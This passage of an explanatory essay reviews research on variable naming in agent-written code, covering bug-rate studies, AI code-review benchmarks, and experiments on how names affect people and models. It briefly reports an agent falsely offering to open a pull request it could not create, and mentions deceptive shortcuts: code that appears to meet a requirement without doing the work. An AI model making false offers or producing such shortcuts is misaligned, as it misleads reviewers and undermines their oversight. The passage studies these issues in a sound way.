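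Reviews of agents' code are a little longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports 11.8% more rounds, a rise from an average of 1.76 comments per conversation to about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes the agent's own replies. In one exchange of 16 turns, the agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then admitted that it could not create one. The reviewer was annoyed about the false offer, not about names or the size of the change.

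The two findings are compatible. Longer discussions may have removed some bugs before the code was merged, or agents may have needed more correction on low-risk tasks. Neither study measured names, and both datasets end in November 2025, before most of the complaints about agents' vocabulary.

### Why a low bug count is not enough

SZZ can link a change to a bug only after someone has noticed and fixed the bug. If the shop never discovers its refund error, the project's history will contain no fix for it, and SZZ will count the pull request with the faulty check as clean. It will also miss a deceptive shortcut, code that appears to meet a requirement without doing the required work, if nobody discovers it. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change may miss its errors, and the bug count will then be too low.

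A clean record also doesn't show that a person reviewed the code. In a sample of public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, which is part of the period covered by the bug comparison. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written pull requests. They caution that such trends can depend on how they are measured. Agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

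Correctness also depends partly on names, because they can help a reviewer notice errors. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Tambon and colleagues of 333 bugs in Python code from earlier models. The most common kinds were misread requirements and missed special cases, which developers also considered the hardest to find and fix. The refund error is of this kind, and a reviewer is more likely to notice it if the line uses `order_total` rather than `ledger_anchor`. Better tests could also catch it, but only if whoever wrote them thought of discounts.

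Some developers also complain that they have to reconstruct the intent behind agents' code. This complaint may be partly about names, even if they never use the word, because names are one of the few places where an author can record intent right beside the code it explains.

Even if volume is the larger problem, it can also make names more important. Suppose a change contains 60 values, each of which a reviewer could trace to its source in a minute. A reviewer with an hour can check them all and hardly needs the names, but one with ten minutes can check only ten and must rely on names for the other 50, or to decide which ten to trace. An engineer who merges eight times as much code without spending more time on review is like the reviewer with ten minutes, and needs names more than engineers did when they had time to read everything.

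This works only up to a point. A reviewer with 30 seconds will probably look at the title, see that the tests passed and approve the change, whatever the variables are called. If the argument is right, names should matter most to reviewers who have time to read the code but not to trace it. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving reviewers the same agent-written change with different names and time limits. Experiments with human-written code provide evidence on the simpler question of whether names matter more than tangled control flow (the order in which a program's steps run).

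Teams could also have another model do the line-by-line reading, as Anthropic has begun to do, and leave the larger decisions to people. Agarwal and colleagues found that some developers already describe their work as auditing and no longer read every line. Some of these developers worry that they will lose track of how their own software works. When it fails, a developer will have to open the file and work out what a name like `ledger_anchor` means.

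## The view that machines should do the reading

Perhaps no developer will have to open that file, because an agent can read it instead. On this view, if people struggle to read code, teams should stop depending on them to read it. Human reviewers rely on names because tracing every value takes too long. An agent can trace `ledger_anchor` back to the list prices in seconds, then do the same for every other value in the change, so it doesn't have to choose which ten of the 60 to check.

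Tests can make names matter even less. A generated test could create thousands of random orders, some with discounts, and check that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid. It would expose the refund error under all five sets of names. Someone would still have to state the rule and confirm that the test expresses it, but the rule is much shorter than the code that implements it. Similarly, programmers hardly ever read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates by fixed rules, whereas an agent has to interpret a request in ordinary language and may misread it.

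At least one team has tried this on a large scale. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a group at OpenAI that spent five months building a product for which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and keeps revising until all the agents approve. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and *Harness engineering* reports that agents now do almost all of the reviewing. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in the result. A product that people use every day can also contain errors that no user has noticed.

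### How many known bugs an AI reviewer finds

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents review code well enough to work without people. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 popular open-source projects and another 800 from two large private code collections at one company.

Half of the public tasks involve a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the change was merged. The researchers took these bugs from review discussions and had a language model remove comments that were not about bugs, including complaints about naming. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would object to `ledger_anchor`.

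The other half involve bugs that people reported after the merge. The researchers started from the pull request that fixed each bug and used SZZ, the tracing method from the comparison of agents' and people's bugs, to find the earlier pull request responsible for most of the repaired lines. SZZ often identifies the wrong change, so Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether those lines had introduced the bug, and the researchers dropped more than a third of the cases as a result. They examined 40 bugs from the finished set by hand and judged 37 of them valid.

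For each task, an agent received the project, the proposed change, and the change's title and description, but was not told that there was a bug. It listed its findings from most to least serious, and three language models voted on whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had caught afterwards. Its combined rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the best rate today is probably higher. The Opus 5 agent's reviews cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes.

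The agents did worse on large changes, changes that mixed code with tests or configuration, and pull requests that fixed bugs. They also missed more minor bugs and more bugs that only made the software awkward to use. Their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files or the project, or running the program.

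This last weakness matters most on private code, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the public ones. That difference explains just a fifth of the fall. The models may also have seen some of the public projects in training, including the later fixes, but could not have seen the private code.

Reading more code would not have helped much. Across six leading models, the agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both gave the intended behaviour, which the code did not have. The variable name `amount_paid` is the same kind of false description, although Yang and colleagues did not test names.

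### Bugs that nobody has found

All these percentages are shares of the bugs that people eventually noticed. Suppose a project contains 100 bugs, people find 60 of them, and an agent would have caught 43 of those 60. The agent scores 72%, but its rate on the other 40 is unknown. That rate could be higher than 72%, because an agent may notice things that people overlook, or much lower, if whatever hid those bugs from people, such as a false comment, also hides them from agents.

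An agent that reported one of the 40 would get no credit for it. The score also doesn't penalise false alarms, although somebody has to check each one, and Opus 5 listed about six findings per review.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Both figures follow from how the researchers built the benchmark. By definition, human reviewers caught every bug in one half of the tasks and none in the other, so the combined rate is

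0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

This is a fair estimate of what the agent would have added to past reviews. It does not measure how often a person reviewing agent-written code today would find a bug. It also assumes that the human reviewers would have found the same problems if they had seen the agent's findings.

The researchers conclude that only narrow, low-consequence changes are ready to go without human review, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on the rest. *Harness Engineering*, published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website in response to OpenAI's post, similarly argues that the tools and checks around agents should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

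### Reviewing with an AI's comments at hand

A controlled experiment provides some evidence on how an AI's findings change a person's own review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 29 developers, all with professional experience. The researchers used GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, and that model is now several generations old.

The developers reviewed small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had seeded the programs with 48 defects to see whether reviewers would find them. Most of the defects made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match the code, and the rest were functional errors. Some reviews started with no comments, some with ChatGPT's comments, and others with a complete list of the seeded defects, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically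 generated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| | Unaided | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded defects found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Developers reported more issues with ChatGPT's help, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They kept 89% of its comments on average and added few important ones of their own. ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the seeded defects on average, and the developers who started from them barely improved on that. These developers commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided group.

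A current model would find more of the defects. In one program, ChatGPT missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16, an error that seems easy for Opus 5 to catch. But human reviewers tend to narrow their attention when they are given a list of findings, and better comments might make this worse by giving them more reason to trust the list. If so, the 82.1% figure is too optimistic for teams that show reviewers the agent's findings first. Tufano and colleagues recommend running the automated review after the person has finished. However, they had so few reviews per condition that they may have missed real differences, including time saved or lost.

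Even the complete list did not save time, because developers had to check each comment against the code. An agent might report that the refund check uses the wrong limit. To confirm this, a developer has to find out what `ledger_anchor` holds, which is the work the agent was supposed to take over. Confidence did not rise either, and Tufano and colleagues suspect this is because the comments pointed to problems without helping people understand the program.

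### Models rely on names too

Having machines read the code would solve the naming problem only if machines did not need good names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with Face/Off, a method that renames identifiers without changing what the code does. They kept each snippet's original names or replaced them with similar words, numbered placeholders, or names from an unrelated snippet.

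The models had to decide whether a description matched the code, find code that answered a query, summarise code in one sentence, and complete a partly written function. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of these tasks for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and illustrates each kind of name with the refund check.

| Names | Illustration | Matching: GPT-4o mini | Matching: DeepSeek | Completion: GPT-4o mini | Completion: DeepSeek |
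|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `refund_amount > order_total` | 88.3 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| Similar words | `repayment_sum > purchase_total` | 84.7 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Placeholders | `var0 > var1` | 79.7 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 89.4 |
| Unrelated | `even_count > odd_count` | 67.9 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 57.5 |

Guessing would score 50% on the matching task, so unrelated names removed about half of GPT-4o mini's advantage over guessing. Search and summary scores also fell most with unrelated names.

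Shen and colleagues tested whether the models were following the false names or were just confused. They had the models choose between the correct description and the description of the snippet that had supplied the names. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but 76% of the time with unrelated names. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the start of a function that computes how far numbers lie from their average. With placeholders, the model finished the function correctly. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the lines it had been given were computing an average.

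Some loss of accuracy is reasonable when names are removed, because names often state what code is for. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer. They asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, and renamed only that variable. Across 317 variables, neither placeholders nor misleading names changed accuracy significantly. Names seem to have much less influence when nearby code makes the answer plain, but nearby code does not reveal the refund error.

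Shen and colleagues showed the models examples of renamed code, or told them to replace all names with placeholders before answering. Both methods improved summaries of misleadingly named code, but scores stayed below those for code with the original names. Training CodeT5, a small model, on code with placeholders raised its score on misleadingly named code from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered its score on normal code from 22.6 to 20.9. These scores measure how closely the model's summaries matched human ones.

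None of these models is current, and newer ones could be less dependent on names. The evidence on that is patchy:

- *Reasoning models from 2025.* *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) asked models to work out types in code before and after behaviour-preserving renaming. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet coped best, and they kept only about 64% and 62% of their accuracy.
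- *Recognising algorithms.* In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), random names reduced the share of algorithms that models such as Llama and Mixtral recognised by just 4 to 5 percentage points.
- *A 2026 model.* *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code.

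The size of the effect evidently depends on the task. *When Names Disappear* (2025) distinguishes between what a model can learn about a program's intent from its wording and what it can learn from the program's actual behaviour. A reviewer of the refund check needs both. No one appears to have published a test that renames the identifiers in CRBugBench's tasks and reruns current agents on them. This would test the effect directly, because renaming would leave all the known bugs in place.

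### Whether people and machines want the same names

Names that help people also seem to help models in ordinary use. Yakubov had eight small models complete 500 Python examples whose variables had been renamed in seven ways. Descriptive names produced the completions closest in meaning to the expected code, scoring 0.874, and obfuscated names produced the furthest, scoring 0.802. A single larger model wrote the examples, renamed the variables and judged the results, so the scores may partly reflect that model's biases.

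In *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too*, the programmer Dave Thomas describes asking Claude what style of code would suit it best, half expecting something cryptic. Claude ran two days of informal experiments, giving other agents the same task with differently written code. It then recommended the style usually advised for people, including long descriptive names and very small functions. It explained that reading a good name takes less time and fewer tokens than working out a variable's purpose from the code. This evidence is anecdotal, since Claude designed the experiments and graded the results alongside Thomas, but it is consistent with Yakubov's finding.

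There is better evidence for code quality as a whole. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) studied 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 projects. They publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing any results. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from faults such as overlong functions, deeply nested conditions and duplicated code. Earlier studies had linked it to how much work the code makes for people. Four AI reviewers examined every pull request, and an agent fixed the problems they found. The researchers repeated this process with each of three language models, then estimated how total token use varied with the CodeHealth score, allowing for the size of the change, the programming language and the project.

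Each additional point of code health was associated with 6.1% fewer tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4.8% fewer for Qwen3.6 and 3.5% fewer for Claude Sonnet 5. These savings compound to between 22% and 35% over the gap between a typical pull request in healthy code, which scored 9.7, and one in unhealthy code, which scored 2.8. On unhealthy code, the reviewers took more turns and read more text without making more comments.

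Most of this seems to come from file size. The typical file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. Once the researchers also allowed for this difference, the association with CodeHealth was no longer statistically detectable. They argue that long files are one way poor structure raises costs, though their data cannot separate the effects of length and structure. One of the researchers works for CodeScene. The faults the study examines individually are structural, so it supports keeping code tidy for machine readers as well as people, but offers no evidence about names.

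Invented terms may still affect people and agents differently. An agent can find and read every use of `ledger_anchor` in a project almost at once, using some extra tokens. A newcomer doing the same search has to open the files one by one and remember what was in them. A team that judged names by how many tokens agents use might therefore find `ledger_anchor` acceptable. But neither Yakubov nor Shen and colleagues tested invented terms, so it isn't known whether agents look them up or, like a hurried reviewer, assume they mean something sensible.

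The completion results hint at another difference. Both models in the table completed more functions correctly with placeholders than with similar words. Shen and colleagues suggest that a similar word can bring in associations that don't quite fit, while `var0` has none. Most people would surely rather read `repayment_sum` than `var0`, but experiments on people would be needed to show whether it helps them find more defects.

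OpenAI's team already organises its code primarily so that Codex can understand it, according to *Harness Engineering*, a summary of Lopopolo's post. Local jargon could build up in such a project without visible trouble, because agents can look up an unfamiliar term each time they encounter it. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues see a similar danger in designing quality scores to minimise agents' token use, since the scores could stop reflecting what the people responsible for the code can follow. CodeHealth, which was designed around human maintenance work, also predicts agents' costs, but a score designed around those costs might not predict how well people understand the code.

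## Do names change how many defects people find, or only how fast?

Suppose ten developers check the shop's refund code. Better names might help all ten find the error in four minutes instead of five, or they might increase the number of developers who find it from five to seven. Finding the error faster saves working time, but the shop overpays fewer customers only if developers find the error more often.

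The Shape of Code's blog post *Identifier names chosen to hold the same information* (2026) says that opinion and habit dominate the debate about naming, with "almost no experimental evidence". This is close to the truth about how many defects people find, but too harsh about speed, which several controlled experiments have measured. None of those experiments used agent-written code, so applying their results to it is an extrapolation.

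### Finding a known defect sooner

In work published in 2006 and 2007, Lawrie and colleagues compared full words, abbreviations and single letters as identifier names. According to *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code* (Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, 2017), they tested about 100 programmers on 12 functions, some from computer science courses and some from working software. The programmers described in their own words what the code did. They understood it better with full words than with single letters. Abbreviations came close to full words, and the difference was not statistically significant. The programmers were not asked to find errors, so the experiment measured only understanding.

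In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional C# developers each search six 15-line functions for errors. The developers had been programming for 14 years on average and knew that each function contained one error. Three of the functions had a semantic defect. The other three had a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without understanding the code.

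Every developer saw all three kinds of name. The abbreviations kept only the first three consonants, except for a few common short forms such as `len`. The letters were assigned alphabetically in order of appearance. Developers could see only seven lines at a time. When they found the error, they pressed a key that stopped the clock while they typed a correction.

| Names | Example | Semantic defects found per minute (mean) | Median time per semantic defect | Syntax errors found per minute (mean) |
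|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | `request` | 0.78 | 84 seconds | 1.76 |
| Abbreviations | `rqs` | 0.65 | 99 seconds | 1.81 |
| Single letters | `a` | 0.66 | 100 seconds | 1.96 |

Developers found semantic defects 19% faster when names were words than when they were abbreviations or letters (p = 0.004). Abbreviations were no better than letters. The differences for syntax errors were not significant, which suggests that words help people understand code, not just read it more easily.

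The average advantage of words was about a third as large as the typical spread in that advantage among developers (effect size d<sub>z</sub> = 0.32). If the advantage followed a bell curve, about 63% of the developers were faster with words and 37% were slower.

Hofmeister and colleagues illustrate why words might help with a login function that compares the password with the stored user name. The faulty comparison is `password == user` with words and `p == u1` with letters. As in the refund check, a reader can see the mistake from that line alone only if the names are descriptive.

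Schankin and colleagues tested whether longer, more descriptive names help more than single words. Their 88 Java developers had a median age of 23, and the researchers recruited some through a student mailing list. Each developer searched four programs of 27 lines, two with a semantic defect and two with a syntax error. In one version, a method was called `camelcase` and its input was `input`, while in the other they were `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` and `underScore`.

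The developers found semantic defects about 29.5 seconds (14%) sooner with the longer names. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the names explained about 2% of the variation in time. With the longer names, the developers also changed reading direction 24% less often and spent a larger share of their time on the lines before the defect. As in the C# experiment, names made no significant difference to finding syntax errors.

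The benefit seemed to depend on experience. Developers with at least seven years of programming took an average of 160 seconds with descriptive names and 208 with short ones, or 23% less time with descriptive names (p = 0.009). For those with six years or less, the averages were 226 and 238 seconds, and the difference was not significant. Experienced developers may know more concepts that a name can bring to mind. They may also be so used to long names that short ones slow them down.

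However, Schankin and colleagues tested each group separately and caution that this does not show whether the groups differ. The experienced group saved 35 seconds more, but a rough calculation from the paper's figures gives that difference a standard error of about 29 seconds, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Lawrie and colleagues expected experienced programmers to depend less on names, but found that experience affected only how confident people were in their descriptions.

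### The developers who never found the defect

In both of these defect-finding experiments, the researchers removed all of a developer's results if the developer failed to find a defect after three attempts. Everyone left in the analysis had therefore found every defect, regardless of which names the code used, so neither experiment measured a detection rate in the ordinary sense.

This exclusion made sense for measuring speed, since a defect that someone never finds has no finding time. But it removed the people who would matter most to a team worried about missed errors. In the C# experiment, the researchers excluded 63 of the 135 people who finished, including 15 who had needed more than three attempts and 14 who had spent over ten minutes on a function. In the Java experiment, 26 people needed too many attempts and 28 took too long. Some people fell into both groups.

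Neither team reports which names these people were reading when they got stuck. If most were reading single letters or short names, better names might noticeably raise the detection rate, but if they were spread evenly across the types of names, names might affect only speed. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

Schankin and colleagues provide limited evidence on this, because they counted the wrong answers that the remaining developers gave before the right one. The number did not differ significantly between short and descriptive names (p = 0.671). Experienced developers averaged 0.2 wrong answers with short names and 0.1 with descriptive ones, and the others averaged 0.2 and 0.4. These developers all succeeded eventually and made few mistakes, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

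Records from real projects have a similar problem. Schankin and colleagues cite a finding by Aman and colleagues that Java methods had more bug fixes when their local variables had names made of several words. Code with descriptive names could have more bugs, or bugs in tersely named code could be more likely to stay hidden, since a project can fix only the bugs that someone notices. Programmers may also give longer names to variables in complicated methods, which are likely to have more bugs anyway.

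### Fixing faults in whole programs

The main evidence that names make little difference comes from four experiments by Scanniello and colleagues, with 100 participants in all. The participants worked on complete programs of 202 to 1,388 lines, which are much closer to real software than a 15-line function. The programs included a contacts list, a hotel reservation system and software for a drinks machine. Each program had one version with only full-word names and another with only abbreviated names. The researchers removed all comments.

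They then seeded both versions with the same faults through small changes such as swapping an operator or deleting a `return`. In 4 of the 24 faults, they replaced a variable with another of a compatible type, as the agent did when it used `order_total` in place of the amount paid. Each participant received six faults to fix in code with full-word names and six in different code with abbreviated names. The score in the table combines the share of faults a participant fixed with the share of their attempted fixes that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

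| Participants | Minutes, full words | Minutes, abbreviations | Score, full words | Score, abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 bachelor's students (C) | 73 | 78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 19 master's students (C) | 39 | 38 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 16 master's students (Java) | 48 | 46 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 16 new professionals (Java) | 48 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Names made no significant difference to time (p = 0.26) or score (p = 0.538). Unlike the two online experiments, these four kept people who missed some faults, so their scores reflect how many faults people dealt with. The average score across all 100 participants was 0.69 with full words and 0.67 with abbreviations.

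One reason for the small difference is that participants did not have to notice the faults themselves. They received a bug report for each one, describing what the program did and what it should have done. In one case, the contacts program cut off the end of some e-mail addresses. Participants could then reproduce the problem and follow it through the code with a debugger, which pauses a program and displays the value of each variable. A good name matters less when someone can see that a variable holds 100 when it should hold 80.

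The abbreviations were also easy to guess. When the researchers later asked participants to write out the full names, the average share of correct answers ranged from 77% to 95% across groups, though many participants left part of the list blank. By contrast, the three-consonant rule in the C# experiment would turn `refund` into `rfn` and `order` into `rdr`. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement about abbreviations. Lawrie and colleagues shortened `isPrimeNumber` to `isPriNum`, which most programmers can still read, and they too found that abbreviations did about as well as words.

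The participants had no time limit, so anyone slowed down by the abbreviations could keep working until they had fixed the faults. They may also have compensated by reading the code differently. Scanniello and colleagues watched six professional developers fix two real faults in a larger Java program, three of them with full words and three with abbreviations. The developers with abbreviations worked more methodically than those with full words, who skimmed and guessed more. They studied the program's structure first and expanded an abbreviation only when they could not understand the code without doing so. The abbreviation group took no longer overall.

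Their results were similar too. All three developers with full words fixed the easier fault, as did two of the three with abbreviations. Nobody fully fixed the harder one, but one developer with full words and two with abbreviations partly fixed it. Three people per group are far too few to compare success rates, but the change in reading style is plausible and could matter to reviewers. Poor names might make some people read more carefully, which would partly offset the harm.

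The result also conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to. Scanniello and colleagues divided each participant's score by the time taken, and this measure of efficiency was higher with full words in all four groups. Across all 100 participants the advantage was about 17%, close to the 19% gain in speed among the C# developers. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.103), and a few very fast participants can dominate such an average, so it is at most a hint that full words helped here too.

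Most of the students thought abbreviations made the faults harder to fix, but their scores barely changed. Developers' complaints about names are therefore a poor measure of how many errors the names cause them to miss.

It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), a review of this research for working programmers, weighs the 19% gain against the null result. It also cites Beniamini and colleagues, who found no difference in comprehension with single-letter names, and concludes that the issue is "not worth worrying about". That advice is reasonable for a team choosing between `length` and `len`, but it doesn't settle the dispute about agents, because a name like `ledger_anchor` isn't an abbreviation that a reader can expand.

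### Predicting what obfuscated code returns

*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read without changing what it does. Unlike the two defect-finding experiments, this study counted right and wrong answers. It also allows a comparison between names and control flow.

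Fifty computer science undergraduates each answered 12 questions in 75 minutes, without being able to run the code. Each question gave them a function, a specific input and the task of working out what the function would return. The researchers used 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and made five versions of each:

- *Original names.* The variables kept their names, but a placeholder, `myFunct`, replaced the name of the function.
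- *Opaque names.* The variables had meaningless names such as `var_bc5a`.
- *Misleading names.* Real names from unrelated code replaced those of both the variables and the function. One function that computed a number sequence became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`.
- *Altered control flow.* A program split the code into small pieces and linked them through extra steps.
- *Both.* This version combined the altered control flow with opaque names.

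No student saw the same function twice. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do*, later divided the same answers by how long the student had used the programming language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | All students | No experience | Up to a year | More than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 40.5 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 40.5 |
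| Opaque names | 38.7 | 26.7 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 26.3 | 37.5 | 55.6 |
| Altered control flow | 34.2 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 40.0 |
| Both | 31.1 | 23.1 | 33.3 | 37.5 |

Replacing the original names with opaque or misleading ones lowered overall accuracy by about two percentage points, compared with six for altered control flow. This does not establish that control flow matters more than names, because each figure for all students is based on only 106 to 131 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the difference between any two versions would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That is larger than any of the drops from the original version, including the nine points for the combined one. The results rule out a huge effect of variable names on this task, but not a moderate one.

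In JavaScript, the program that altered the control flow also rewrote numbers in hexadecimal, which confused some students, so this wasn't a pure test of structure either. Nguyen and colleagues also cite experiments by Ceccato and colleagues in which renaming hindered people more than some more complicated kinds of obfuscation. It is still unclear whether renaming or tangled control flow does more harm.

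The results were opposite in the two languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% with the original names to 21% with opaque ones and 26% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 38% with the original names to 53% with opaque ones and 50% with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, and that without them students traced the code more carefully. This resembles the methodical reading that Scanniello and colleagues observed. But the experiment included only ten functions in each language and used a different program to obfuscate the code in each, so the contrast may have little to do with the languages.

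It also affects the overall averages. The students found the Python questions easier, and a larger share of the answers with opaque names were on Python. If both languages count equally, accuracy is 36.9% with opaque names and 38.1% with misleading ones, which reverses their order in the table. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about which kind of name is worse.

The most surprising result in the table is that students with more than a year's experience did better with misleading names (15 correct answers out of 27, or 55.6%) than with the original ones (17 out of 42, or 40.5%). Le and colleagues call these students experts and suggest that they relied on the structure of the code instead of its names. But the result doesn't show that misleading names help experienced reviewers, because the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 24 points, and an undergraduate with a year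 or two of Python is not an expert by the standards of a software company.

Response times changed more clearly than accuracy. Students took an average of 140 seconds with the original names and about a minute longer with any of the obfuscated versions, including those where only the names had changed. Correct answers tended to be quicker than wrong ones in most versions, but they were slower with misleading names, perhaps because quick readers believed the names while slower ones checked them against the code.

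The experiment probably understates how much names can matter. A function's name is often the best clue to its purpose, but even the version with original names called the function `myFunct`. The misleading names were also less deceptive than `amount_paid` in the refund check, a name the reader expects to see there. A reader can soon tell that `_lastNSecs` doesn't belong in a function that adds up a number sequence. Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, which used more closely related names, suggests that such names can be worse than meaningless ones.

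### From these tasks to a review

Predicting an output is also only part of a reviewer's job. A careful student who was asked whether the shop's code allows a $90 refund on a $100 order with a $20 discount would trace the values and correctly answer yes under any of the five sets of names. The student would have no reason to object, because they aren't told that the refund should be refused. A reviewer has to compare what the code does with what it should do. The name `order_total` makes that comparison easier than `ledger_anchor` does, but a test of output prediction doesn't measure the difference.

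In the fault-fixing experiments, the equivalent task would come with a report that a customer who used a discount was refunded more than they paid. A developer could enter that order, watch the check compare 90 with 100, and trace where the 100 came from. Names would save a little time at most. But a reviewer sees the code before any customer has complained, and nobody has told them to think about discounts.

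The C# and Java developers did not have a bug report, but they knew that every function contained an error. Hofmeister and colleagues think this made them search harder than they normally would, and that names may matter more when a reader has to decide whether anything is wrong. This is plausible, since someone who expects an error will trace even a line that looks right. The developers also had nothing to lose by being suspicious, whereas a reviewer who questions every line of a correct change wastes a colleague's time. None of these experiments tested how often people raise false alarms on code without a defect.

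The C# developers also had help that someone reviewing an agent's code may not get. A comment at the top of each function stated its purpose and listed what every variable stood for, even in the version with single letters. For the refund check, such a comment would have explained that `b` was the order total. Developers spent longer on these comments when the names were abbreviations or letters, so looking up meanings probably accounted for part of the 19%. Without the list, they would have had to work out the meanings from the code, which would presumably have taken even longer and might have led some to give up or guess.

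Reviewers may also know the project, the business rule and the colleague who requested the change, unlike the participants, and any of these could make up for a poor name. On the other hand, a value in a real project may come from another file, which makes it slower to trace. In a 15-line function, a reader can find where `b` got its value in a few seconds, so a good name can help only a little. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger.

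None of these studies tested a coined term either. Single letters are probably the closest substitute, but a reader is more likely to look up `b` than `ledger_anchor`. A reader who skips the lookup would save time but miss the defect, so an experiment that measured only speed could make the coined term look better than the single letter.

The biggest difference is probably time pressure. When people can take as long as they like, slower reading costs minutes. When they have to stop, some of the defects they would have found later go unfound, so a difference in speed becomes a difference in detection. The median times from the C# experiment can illustrate this. Suppose that a developer who has not yet found the defect always has the same chance of spotting it in the next second. If m is the median finding time, then

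share of defects found by time t = 1 − 2<sup>−t/m</sup>

With m = 84 seconds for words and 100 for single letters, a developer who stops after 84 seconds finds 50% of the defects with words and 44% with letters. After ten minutes, the developer finds 99% and 98%. The gap is widest, at about six points, when the developer stops after roughly two minutes. The same names could therefore seem important to a reviewer in a hurry but not to one who takes longer, although real reviewers won't follow this curve exactly and the gap might be wider on longer code.

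Unaided reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found only half of the seeded defects, even though they took 42 minutes on average, so names could affect how many defects people find. But a gap of six points is hard to detect. An experiment that randomly assigned each review to words or letters would need more than 1,100 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 50% from 44%. The four fault-fixing experiments had 100 participants in total, each of whom worked under both conditions without a time limit. These experiments found no difference in how many faults people fixed, but that is weak evidence that names make no difference to a reviewer who has only two minutes. A study of agent-written code would have to be much larger or use a more sensitive measure.

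## Is an invented term a cost paid once or at every review?

Participants in the naming experiments saw each function only once, so the results can't show whether a strange name gets easier with use. A reviewer who works on the shop's code every week will see `ledger_anchor` many times. Looking it up takes a few minutes, and they will have to do it again at each review if they forget the meaning in between.

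### The case for coining terms

Suppose the shop sometimes charges a customer for an order that never reaches the warehouse. Developers have to detect, report and refund these orders, and they don't want to write "a paid order that the warehouse never received" each time. If the team calls this a ghost order, a newcomer learns one term and can then read `count_ghost_orders` and `refund_ghost_order` without help.

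Every large project builds up a vocabulary like this, because ordinary language lacks words for much of what a program handles. Deißenböck and Pizka found that 80% to 89% of the distinct identifiers in three large Java systems were compounds of several words. One version of Eclipse had 142,275 different names built from 11,482 words. By comparison, a second-language speaker needs about 5,000 words to read academic English. The Eclipse word count is somewhat inflated because it treats `frag`, `frags` and `fragment` as three words. Over 38 months, Eclipse's code nearly doubled and the number of names grew at about the same rate, but the number of words grew by only about half. Many of the new names were therefore new combinations of words the project already had.

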